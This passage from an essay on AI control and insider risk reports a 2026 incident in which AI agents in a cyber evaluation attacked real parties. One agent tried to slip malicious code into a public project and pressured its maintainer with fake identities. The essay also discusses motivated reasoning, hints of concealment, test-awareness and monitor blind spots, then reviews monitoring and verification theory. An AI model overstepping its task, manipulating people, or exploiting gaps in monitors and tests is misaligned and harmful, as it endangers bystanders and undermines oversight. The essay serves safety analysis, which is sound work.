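There are limits to what inspecting a model can show. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The company based this explanation on the model's written reasoning. After reruns and an analysis of the model's internal activity, it decided that the model's own statements did not justify such a strong claim.

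The effects of retraining are also uncertain. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is a large improvement, but Anthropic did not find a definitive cause for the original behaviour, so it has less reason to trust that the problem has been fixed. Still, no employer has comparable powers.

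### Extending insider-risk programmes to AI

In the memorandum *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) propose extending the United States government's existing insider-risk programmes to AI models. The memorandum comes mainly from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related behaviour. They argue that models now have both authorised access and the ability to use it in damaging ways, which together make someone an insider risk. The Department of War has put models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users.

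The government's definition of insider risk covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", including harm caused by carelessness or by people who think they are doing right. This definition suits AI because an agency can apply it without first deciding whether a model has hostile aims. But most existing rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover models. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a model could therefore pose a greater risk than a human in the same position, who is already subject to an insider-risk programme.

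They recommend that agencies test models adversarially in the settings where they will work, and monitor them continuously so that staff can block and report misaligned actions. They also want control measures to prevent harm from models that get past both. A programme should define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and how an agency would withdraw it.

These are sensible measures, and the memorandum acknowledges that misbehaviour in a test does not show that a model will misbehave in use. But it goes too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people, because the defences differ even if the harms are the same. Vetting for a security clearance covers things like a person's debts and foreign ties, which have no obvious counterpart in a model. The powers that most help the defender also belong largely to the developer.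 An agency that only uses a model generally cannot retrain it and may not be able to see its full reasoning, so a government programme would need the developer's cooperation to benefit from those powers.

### The British incident of July 2026

The British evaluation mentioned in the first section illustrates what insider risk from a model can look like. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a test of how well AI agents carry out cyberattacks. The agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. To measure the models at their most capable, the institute gave them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

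In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

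The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. No agent tried to break out of the test environment. The agents didn't need to, because the institute had already given them internet access to download tools. The case therefore resembles an insider's misuse of legitimate access more than a break-in. The most serious attempt was also stopped by a kind of check that companies use against insiders, in which a person reviews a proposed change. The institute acknowledged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

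The behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour. The institute had not been monitoring the test itself while it ran. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026), after tightening internet access, introducing monitoring that works during a test and changing how it designs evaluations. In a later account of the incident, UK AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, a requirement that AI control also places on companies.

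### Hostility or excessive zeal

According to UK AISI, the agents went out of bounds because they were trying to complete their task. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed otherwise. Faulty instructions cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Anthropic reached a similar view of its own four incidents, in which it found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to evade oversight. Unlike a hostile insider, who works against the employer, these agents were in a sense working too hard for theirs, to the detriment of bystanders.

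Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that this belief, if it was one, had surprisingly little influence on what the model did, which suggests that the agents had not simply made a mistake. They edited the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on during its long task, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the situation.

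After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But with all 16 additions, it still carried on with the attack in every observed sample. When a section telling it not to attack was also added, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The explicit ban was therefore much more effective than the evidence of harm. This fits zeal better than hostility, since a model that wanted to do harm for its own sake would have little reason to obey, unless it was pretending. Järviniemi and colleagues call the behaviour "motivated reasoning". The model's bad arguments all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let it continue. For example, it took signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although plenty of real programmers use them. The investigators think the model was probably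 trying to finish the task, but they say its motive is hard to analyse. Much of their evidence is the model's own reasoning and answers, and their experiments took place in simulations.

Two of Anthropic's findings about Mythos 5 are harder to explain by zeal alone. In its separate incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Analysis of its internal activity also weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. These findings are weak evidence of concealment and fall well short of showing a plan against the developer.

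Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such behaviour is. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of samples, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Four other models did so in 0.3% to 8% of samples, and two never did. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to recognise an alignment test.

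The models' reasons for holding back are perhaps more informative than the rates. Some models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 had a perfect record in this last stage of the test, so it would look safe if you counted only completed attempts. If its stated reasons are accurate, it might behave worse if it were more capable or the obstacles were smaller.

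The difference between zeal and hostility matters less for AI control than one might expect. The control claim covers every strategy the agent can carry out, and a harmful strategy does the same damage when it serves an assigned task. Like a hostile agent, one that looks for a way around whatever blocks its task is choosing its actions to defeat the defences, at least until the task is done. Copies can also coordinate without a shared hostile plan, as in the British incident, where the task gave them a common goal. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

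An overzealous agent still differs from a scheming model in practice. An overzealous agent is most dangerous when it is stuck, so a company can reduce the risk by setting tasks that have a permitted solution, stating the limits plainly and training models to accept failure. It is also likely to leave a visible trail. A scheming model could behave well on both easy and hard tasks until it had a good opportunity. Catching the agents in these incidents is therefore only weak evidence that the same safeguards would catch a scheming model.

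Safeguards designed for schemers can also miss an overzealous agent. Anthropic tested a monitor, meant mainly to detect catastrophic sabotage, on the transcript of its Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Monitors that Anthropic had recently built to block this kind of behaviour caught it reliably. A company has to test its monitors against bad reasoning as well as deliberate deception, even if the control claim covers every strategy in principle.

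## Workarounds that fail when the system can respond to them

Computer scientists developed most of their workarounds for programs that do not react to being checked. An ordinary bug stays the same whether or not anyone is looking for it. A misaligned model may change its behaviour in response to checks, so a workaround that has worked very well against bugs could be of little use for AI control. Four common workarounds differ in how well they work against such a model: restricting the class of programs, recognising known bad patterns, testing, and relying on problems that are too hard to compute.

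### Restricting the class of programs

A type system is a set of rules that software checks before it lets a program run. One rule might be that a program never treats a customer's name as a memory address. Rice's theorem rules out a check that accepts exactly the programs that behave well, so the designers of type systems settle for one that rejects every program that breaks the rules, including many that would have done no harm.

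This approach holds up against intelligent opponents because it rejects a program whenever there is doubt. Web browsers rely on it to run WebAssembly, a format for code from websites the user may have no reason to trust. The browser type-checks the code first and refuses to run anything that fails, however ingenious it is.

Verified kernels extend the idea to a whole piece of software. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls other programs' access to memory and devices. In 2009 an Australian team completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, a kernel of roughly 8,700 lines of C code, follows its mathematical specification. The proof, about 200,000 lines long, covers every sequence of requests that other programs might make, whether a bug or an adversary produces them.

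An adversary can still attack the proof's assumptions. The seL4 proof assumes that the processor works as its makers describe, and it leaves out timing. In 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that extract secrets from many common processors by measuring how long certain operations take. These attacks did not invalidate the proof, since they fell outside what it covered. But the assumptions were few enough for people to list and examine, which is close to what Yudkowsky's security mindset requires.

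Large trained networks fall outside the class of programs that anyone can verify in this way. The program that runs a language model mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it would easily pass a type check, but the check would establish only that the output is a list of probabilities, one for each token. No type system has a rule for determining whether the resulting text is a sensible bug fix or a disguised deletion, which depends on billions of trained weights.

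Fred Cohen, who began the formal study of computer viruses, found a similar trade-off. Cohen (1984) showed that a system could hope to be safe from viruses only if it limited sharing and the onward flow of information, allowed no sharing at all, or could not run general-purpose programs. He thought only limited sharing was of practical interest. A company with an AI agent is in much the same position. It could settle for a narrower, more predictable system, but it is paying for general ability. It can more easily limit what passes between the agent and everything else and prove properties of the software that enforces those limits, as Moon and Varshney do, although these proofs do not cover the model itself.

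### Recognising known bad patterns

Antivirus software gives an approximate answer. A traditional scanner checks each file for features of known viruses, and its makers accept that it will miss some viruses and flag some harmless files.

Anyone who builds a virus detector has to accept some errors. Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) gives a short proof that perfect detection is impossible. Cohen counts a program as a virus if it infects other programs. Suppose a detector could always determine from a program's text whether it is a virus. A programmer could then write a program that runs the detector on its own text and infects other programs only if the detector clears it. The detector is wrong either way, because the program infects nothing if it is classed as a virus and spreads if it is cleared.

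The proof uses the same trick as the halting problem, but here the trick is more realistic, because the program checks the detector's verdict and does the opposite, as an adversary would. This requires access to the detector. Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* gives a second proof that needs no such access. It works like Alfonseca and colleagues' HaltHarm argument, with an infection routine in place of the harmful one, so a perfect detector would solve the halting problem. Keeping the detector secret therefore cannot make detection perfect, although it makes a real attacker's work harder.

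In practice, the order of moves matters more than undecidability, because the side that moves second can defeat the other. Cohen points out that a detector can catch any particular virus, but that a virus can also be written to escape any particular detector. Cohen's example is a virus that writes 1234567 on the first line of each file it infects. A scanner that looks for this line will stop the virus, but an attacker who knows about the scanner can change the line to 123456.

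Antivirus companies have dealt with this for decades by responding to viruses after seeing them, as often as they can. When a new virus appears, they study it and send their customers an update. The first victims suffer, but most people get the update before they encounter the virus. According to Evans, the companies also weigh the annoyance of false alarms against the viruses they would otherwise miss. This works tolerably well because attackers reuse their viruses and society can absorb the first losses.

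Neither of these conditions is safe to assume with a capable misaligned model. A model that can devise a new approach doesn't have to reuse an old one, and if its first success is a catastrophe, defenders may not get another chance. For lesser misbehaviour, the antivirus cycle carries over fairly well. For instance, Anthropic's newer monitors reliably caught the behaviour that its sabotage monitor had mostly missed, although somebody had to have that behaviour in mind first.

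A detector can be useful even against an opponent who knows how it works. Cohen suggested reporting any program that makes unusually many requests of a kind rare in normal use. A virus whose author knows the reporting threshold can stay below it but will then spread more slowly. Similarly, a company that blocks the known forms of sabotage may leave a model with only slower or less effective ones, which gives the overseer more time to notice.

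Cohen also described a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had described a compiler that recognises the login program and secretly adds a back door to it. Cohen proposed writing a new login program so different from the old one that the "best AI program of the day" could not match them in the time available. It was safe to assume in 1984 that this could be done. A company that hopes to disguise something from an AI model today is making the same assumption, but today's models are far more capable.

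### Testing and average-case performance

Testing drops the demand to cover every input. A company tries a sample and draws a conclusion about the rest. Suppose that it gives the software agent 3,000 trial tasks and finds no destructive change in any of them. If the agent fails with probability p on each task, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that the company cannot reasonably rule out:

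p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

The statistical rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence after 3,000 trials without a failure. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 trials would pass without a failure less than one time in twenty. That bound is modest for an agent that proposes 1,000 changes a day, because a rate of 0.1% would still allow about one destructive change a day. The company would need three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

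Engineers of safety-critical systems ran into this limit long ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that certain aircraft equipment suffer fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine. By the paper's account, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive. But the paper concluded that no existing method could show that a system relying on complex software met it.

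Fixing faults found in testing improves reliability less and less. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose engineers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

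Faster computers have since made much longer tests practical. Looking back on their argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that the main doubt is then about something else, such as whether engineers can trust the software that runs the tests and judges the results. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

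All of these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. For ordinary software, choosing a representative sample is difficult but possible. But a model that acts differently when it detects a test can make its failure rate under test arbitrarily low without changing how it behaves in use, and the rule of three bounds only the rate under test.

Suppose a misaligned agent sabotages 1% of its real tasks and 1% of the tests it mistakes for real tasks, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in those. Its failure rate under test is then one in 10,000, so 3,000 trials have roughly a 74% chance of revealing no sabotage. In that case, the company would announce a failure rate below 0.1% when the true rate was 1%. If the agent recognised every test, further tests of the same kind would add nothing.

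Recent models often suspect they are being tested, as GPT-6 Astra did in most of the simulated runs that followed the British incident. This suspicion could distort the results in either direction, because a scheming model would have reason to hold back, while an overzealous one might go further than usual if it thought nothing around it was real.

Average figures have a related weakness even when nobody is concealing anything, because they depend on how the agent chooses its actions. Suppose a check always catches 99 of 100 possible actions and never catches the other one. It misses 1% of the time if the agent picks at random, but 100% of the time if the agent knows about the gap and picks the missed action.

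An agent that doesn't know where the gap is has to guess, and a wrong guess exposes the agent. So the 1% figure may still be roughly right for a model that knows nothing about the check and gets few attempts. The company can also remove the fixed gap by having the check cover every kind of action, with an independent 1% chance of missing each one. The average miss rate stays the same, but the agent gains nothing by choosing one kind of action over another. Customs officers and tax inspectors use random inspection for much the same reason. Randomizing works only if the agent can't predict the random choices and can't make enough attempts for one to get through by luck.

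Ordinary testing is still good evidence about honest mistakes, and a failure in a test is informative whatever the agent believed. For hostile behaviour, control evaluations test the safeguards against a red team that is trying to defeat them, so the result does not depend on the model behaving well. However, the red team may not be good enough, a problem machine-learning researchers have already run into.

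Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, described that experience in a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. About ten years earlier, researchers had found that they could make image classifiers fail with changes too small for a person to notice. In Carlini's example, a model correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence, then labels an almost identical picture as guacamole with 99% confidence. Attackers find these changes with gradient descent, the method developers use to train the model, but they adjust the picture to increase errors instead of adjusting the model to reduce them.

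Researchers kept publishing defences that did not work, even though an automatic search for weaknesses was available to everyone and should have made defences easy to evaluate. Carlini examined one from a leading security conference whose classifier was right on 92% of ordinary test images. The attack that came with the published code raised the classifier's accuracy instead of lowering it. Carlini changed one character so that the attack pushed in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. The best defences also improved little in accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images in the four years after 2020, although researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on the subject in a decade.

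A failed attack can mean that the defence is strong or that the attacker is weak. Carlini recommends that even people who worry only about accidents think in terms of an adversary, because an adversary gives an estimate of the worst case. If someone trying hard to cause a failure can't, chance is unlikely to cause it either. But this holds only if the adversary is competent, and the designers of a defence have often been poor at attacking it.

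Carlini expected language models to be harder to evaluate than image classifiers. No mathematical function determines exactly whether a text contains instructions for building a bomb, so an automatic search has no exact target. Text also consists of discrete tokens, which makes gradient descent awkward. Carlini could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but thought nobody could do this for a language model. But text has far fewer possible variations than images, so defences might be easier to build.

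Carlini advised against choosing a problem that includes the whole problem of adversarial examples. AI control partly follows this advice, because a company can prevent some outcomes with access limits that involve no neural network, so it doesn't have to build a model that nobody can fool. If the overseer includes an AI monitor, though, the problem returns, because the agent's output is the monitor's input. Image researchers assumed an attacker with full access to the classifier, which Carlini thought might have been too hard a problem. A company can make its own problem easier by keeping the agent from accessing the monitor's weights.

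### Computational hardness

Cryptography also has an impossibility result to work around. A cipher has perfect secrecy if someone who intercepts an encrypted message learns nothing about its content, however much computing power they have. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that this requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. If an intercepted text reveals nothing, every possible message must still be a candidate. Each key decrypts the text to only one message, so there must be a different key for every candidate. To send a gigabyte of arbitrary data in perfect secrecy, the two sides therefore need a gigabyte of key, which they must share in advance and cannot safely reuse.

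Everyday encryption gets by with keys of 128 or 256 bits because its designers gave up on protection against an unlimited attacker. They assume instead a bounded attacker, who may use any method but can carry out only so many steps of computation. The claim they want has the same form as the control claim:

Pr(A breaks the scheme) ≤ ε, for every algorithm A that takes at most T steps

Designers set T far beyond what any foreseeable computer could manage. This is also a worst-case guarantee, and it assumes a limit on the opponent's computers but not on the opponent's intelligence.

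Nobody has proved such a claim outright for the schemes in everyday use. For many schemes, cryptographers prove that anyone who could break the scheme quickly could also quickly solve a particular mathematical problem, which they conjecture is hard. Intelligence matters again here, because a sufficiently clever opponent might find a fast method that everyone else had missed. As the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, public-key cryptography relies on only a handful of these problems, and too few people have worked on them to be certain that no good attacks remain.

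In July 2026 Anthropic published such an attack, found by an AI model, on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers and a candidate for a United States standard. HAWK's security depended on the lattice isomorphism problem, which is roughly the problem of finding the rotation that turns one lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) into another. People knew that this was the part to worry about. In May 2026, *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (Mattsson and Apon, 2026) discussed a statement that a main challenge for HAWK would be a fuller understanding of its "relatively novel security assumptions".

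Earlier work had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice if it could be found efficiently, but had left open whether it could. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The work took 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the researcher directing it was not an expert on lattices. The attack still takes exponential time, so HAWK's designers could have restored the scheme's strength by doubling the size of the keys, but that would have removed much of its appeal, which was efficiency. They withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), though Anthropic had told them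 of the attack in June.

The cryptographic scheme HAWK had survived two years of expert review before a model found an attack on it. According to the blog post, the model used well-known tools but applied them more thoroughly than anyone had before. Evidence for a hardness assumption consists largely of failed attempts to refute it, so the strength of that evidence depends on how capable the people who tried were. A stronger opponent can therefore undermine an assumption that looked well supported. But because HAWK's designers had stated their assumption, other people could tell what else the attack affected. Falcon, a related scheme that rests on a different problem, was unaffected.

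On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice-based cryptographic schemes already in use. The main result is a quantum algorithm for problems on "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient. Two United States standards depend on such lattices, ML-KEM for setting up encryption keys and ML-DSA for producing digital signatures. Most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

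The algorithm changes how quickly the number of steps an attacker needs grows with n, the size of each structured component. If breaking a scheme takes about 2ⁿ steps, doubling n squares that number. With the new algorithm, the number of steps grows roughly as n raised to the power log n, as long as the number of components stays fixed. If it is exactly n to the power log₂ n, doubling n multiplies it by only 2n². Larger components therefore add much less security than cryptographers had thought.

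The standards, however, use small components and add more of them to reach higher levels of security, which greatly increases the computation the new attack needs. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the weakest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need fewer operations, and even they are infeasible in practice. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them.

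Anthropic announced that its "long-term confidence" in both standards had fallen, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026). The American standards agency, NIST (2026), replied on 3 December that it remained confident in them and urged organisations to move to quantum-resistant cryptography faster. CIRG expects the attack to improve and recommends choosing the highest security level that an application can tolerate, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly.

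A conjecture can also be refuted without any practical effect. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory, the new algorithm still tries every possibility. Other discoveries may have more practical effect. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that American agencies disclosed on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though these posed no immediate and widespread threat.

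Of the four workarounds, computational hardness comes closest to what AI control needs, because it assumes an intelligent opponent from the start. Control can borrow cryptography directly, for example by requiring a digital signature on every human approval so that an agent cannot forge one. But control has no comparable hardness conjecture about the model. A cryptographer can name a problem thought to be hard, prove that breaking the scheme requires solving it, and invite others to try. Nobody has shown that a model would have to solve any particular hard problem to get a destructive change past an overseer. The set Π of strategies in the control claim also depends on what one particular agent can do, which the company has to measure, whereas the bounded attacker's set includes every algorithm below a stated number of steps.

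The lack of a conjecture also makes it hard to build in a safety margin. Someone who doubts a cipher can lengthen the key, with little extra computation, and calculate how much harder the best known attack becomes. A company that doubts its oversight can add a second reviewer or a stricter access rule, but it has no formula for how much more capable a model would need to be to evade that oversight.

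## How monitoring a running program avoids an undecidable question

An execution monitor watches a program run and intervenes before a forbidden step, so it does not have to predict whether the program will ever take that step. HaltHarm, the program in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof, runs an arbitrary program and then calls a harmful routine. No algorithm can determine in every case whether HaltHarm will reach the harmful call, because that depends on whether the other program halts. But a monitor that checks every call before the computer carries it out can block the harmful one. If the other program never halts, HaltHarm never makes that call, and the monitor does not need to intervene.

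The monitor only has to decide whether the next step is forbidden, given the steps so far. The program has taken finitely many steps, so for many rules an algorithm can always decide this. The answer doesn't depend on how clever the program is, because any program has to call the harmful routine to use it. Monitoring therefore avoids the weakness that makes virus scanners and tests unreliable against an intelligent opponent, as long as the monitor can recognise the forbidden step.

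### Safety properties and a monitor with two states

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what kinds of rules a monitor can enforce by observing the steps of a running program and terminating the program if it is about to break a rule. Such monitors include firewalls and most of the protection mechanisms in operating systems, but not tools that analyse a program's text to work out what it might do later.

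A monitor of this kind has to decide on the basis of a single run, up to the present moment. Schneider showed that it can therefore enforce only safety properties. In computer science, a safety property is a requirement whose every violation shows up at some finite point in a run, after which nothing the program does can put it right. If P is the set of acceptable runs, σ is any run and σ[..i] is its first i steps, then P is a safety property when:

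σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ P, for every continuation τ

"Never write to this file" is a safety property, because the first write breaks the rule permanently. The term doesn't imply danger, so "Never print the letter q" is also a safety property.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending a message after reading a file, which a company might adopt to prevent leaks. The monitor is an automaton with two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first, where it allows every step, and moves to the second when the program reads a file. There it allows every step except sending. Two short traces show how it works:

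| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Send: allowed, state stays "no file read" | Read file: allowed, state becomes "file read" | Calculate: allowed | Read file: allowed |
| B | Read file: allowed, state becomes "file read" | Calculate: allowed | Send: forbidden, so the monitor ends the program | Never happens |

The automaton stores only one fact about the past, but that is enough to catch a harmful combination of harmless steps. Such combinations were a difficulty for Melo and colleagues' plan to build systems from parts already proved safe. However, the monitor also stops some harmless programs, such as one that reads a public price list and then sends a greeting, which leaks nothing.

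A company can run several monitors at once, and the program must then satisfy all of their rules. Adding a monitor cannot undermine the others, because ruling out more runs never violates a safety property.

### What checks and monitors can enforce

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with checks that accept or reject a program before it runs. Such a check must reach the right verdict on every program in finite time, so it can enforce exactly the decidable policies. "The program stops within 100 steps" is decidable because a program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time, and a checker can try every input of that length. For an undecidable policy such as "the program eventually stops", a checker has to enforce a stricter policy that is decidable, as type systems do.

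A monitor can do nearly everything such a check can, because it can run the check as soon as the program loads. It can also enforce some undecidable policies. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of protecting a disk's boot sector, the part a computer reads when it starts up. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever write there, for the same reason as with HaltHarm's harmful call. A monitor lets the program run and blocks the write if the program attempts it.

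Monitors can enforce a policy in this way only if it is co-recursively enumerable. This means that some algorithm can search any program for violations and will eventually find one and stop if the program breaks the policy, but will search forever if the program complies. "This program never halts" is a policy of this kind, because anyone who runs a program that does halt will eventually see it do so.

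The first half of the proof supposes that a monitor enforces some policy by testing whether each finite history of steps is acceptable. We can then search a program for violations by listing every history it could produce in one step, then in two, then in three, and so on, testing each one and stopping at the first that is unacceptable. There are only finitely many histories of each length, because the program can read only finitely many different inputs in that many steps. A program that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps, so the search will find the violation. If the program complies, the search never stops.

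Suppose a search procedure V stops if the program it examines breaks the policy and runs forever otherwise. A monitor that can read the program's text can run V alongside the program. After the program's nth step, the monitor runs V for n steps and ends the program if V has stopped. The monitor eventually interrupts every program that breaks the policy and never interrupts one that complies.

Researchers had taken this result as an exact account of what monitors can do. Hamlen and colleagues pointed out that detecting a violation "sooner or later" may be too late. In their example, a service lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back. When the program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. The monitor should therefore let the announcement through only if the program will never use the resource again, but deciding this in advance is as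 hard as the halting problem. The policy still counts as co-recursively enumerable, because the monitor can wait and see whether the program uses the resource after the announcement. By the time the monitor sees a violation, however, two programs may be using the resource at once.

The policies a monitor can enforce also depend on how it can intervene. A monitor that can only terminate programs cannot enforce a rule that programs must never terminate. For these reasons, Hamlen and colleagues narrowed the class to those co-recursively enumerable policies that program rewriting could also enforce. A rewriter modifies each program before it runs so that the result obeys the policy, without changing the behavior of any program that already obeyed it.

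### Secrets and promises

A monitor cannot enforce some rules because they are about more than one run. Suppose a program has access to a secret number and prints "blue". This reveals something about the number only if the program would have printed something else had the number been different. The leak is a difference between runs, and the monitor observes only one of them. Schneider concluded that no execution monitor can precisely enforce a ban on information flowing from one place to another. Monitors meant to prevent leaks instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading.

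Other rules, called liveness properties, require that something good eventually happens, such as every user getting access to a shared printer. However long a user has waited, access might still come later, so the monitor can never conclude that the program has broken the rule. Schneider also describes a monitor for a shop that, once a customer has paid, allows the seller to do nothing except deliver. This prevents the seller from moving on to other business, but the seller can still stop work and deliver nothing.

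This limit matters for AI control because control is meant to prevent, among other things, a model from sabotaging its own work. A monitor can keep a bad repair away from the live systems, but it cannot make the software agent write a good one. An agent that deliberately works badly may never take a forbidden step.

Some of these limits disappear if the monitor can do more than end the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which can hold back a program's actions and carry them out later. Consider the rule that a program which does anything at all must eventually perform an audit. This is a liveness property, and a monitor that can only stop programs cannot enforce it. An edit automaton can hold back every action while letting the program continue as if the actions had happened. When the program performs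 the audit, the automaton releases them all. If the program never performs the audit, none of its actions take effect, and doing nothing complies with the rule.

The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, where an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are acceptable. The automaton therefore gets repeated chances to release the actions it has been holding. The method doesn't work for the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program might always open a new file before closing the previous one, so that every file is eventually closed but at least one is always open. The automaton would then hold back the program's actions forever, even though the program complies with the rule.

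The monitor must also be able to let the program continue as if an action has happened. Ligatti and colleagues note that this is impossible for an email if the program's next steps depend on the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. Time-sensitive actions raise a similar problem. Software development is unusually well suited to holding actions back, because a code change can usually wait in a file without affecting anybody. The software agent's proposals already work this way, since they don't affect customers until the overseer releases them.

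*Kairos* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents in general. It holds an agent's effects in a staging area and checks them just before they become permanent. If the monitor refuses an effect, it has to notify the agent, which would otherwise continue as though the effect had taken place. *Kairos* also argues that when violations are rare, checking this late has less overhead than blocking each proposal. Violations probably are rare for most agents most of the time, but control also has to work for an agent that commits them often.

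### Removing access instead of detecting misuse

Hamlen and colleagues' most useful example for AI control is a file whose existence a company wants to keep secret. Untrusted programs can ask for a list of the files in the secret file's directory. The policy requires each program to behave exactly as it would if the secret file weren't there.

No monitor can enforce this, because it would have to compare what the program does with what the program would have done in a directory without the file. Deciding whether two such behaviours match is even harder than the halting problem. Running two copies of the program side by side, one with the file and one without, does not help. The copies may do equivalent things at different speeds, so the monitor might have to wait indefinitely to find out whether one will catch up with the other.

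A rewriter can easily enforce the policy by changing the program so that any list it receives leaves out the secret file. This prevents the program from reacting to the file and changes nothing if the program would have ignored it anyway. The company can therefore enforce the policy without ever finding out which kind of program it had.

The software agent might need a customer database for testing its changes. If it uses the real records, no monitor can establish that they have no influence on what it writes afterwards. If the company gives it invented records instead, and it cannot get at the real ones some other way, it has no real customer data to leak, whatever its abilities and intentions. This is a strong argument for least privilege, the practice of granting only the access that a task requires. Least privilege stops helping when the task requires the secret. An agent that has to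 find out why a particular customer's payment failed probably needs to see that customer's record.

Rewriting also has limits. For example, any rewriter that ensures every program halts on at least one input must also change some programs that already halt on one.

### Anderson's reference monitor and its conditions

The mathematical results assume that the monitor works. Engineers had considered what this requires long before Schneider's paper. The United States Air Force commissioned a study of how people with different security clearances could safely share computers. In the resulting *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) argued that the main threat was a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run arbitrary programs. AI agents pose a similar insider threat.

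The study recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. It set three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

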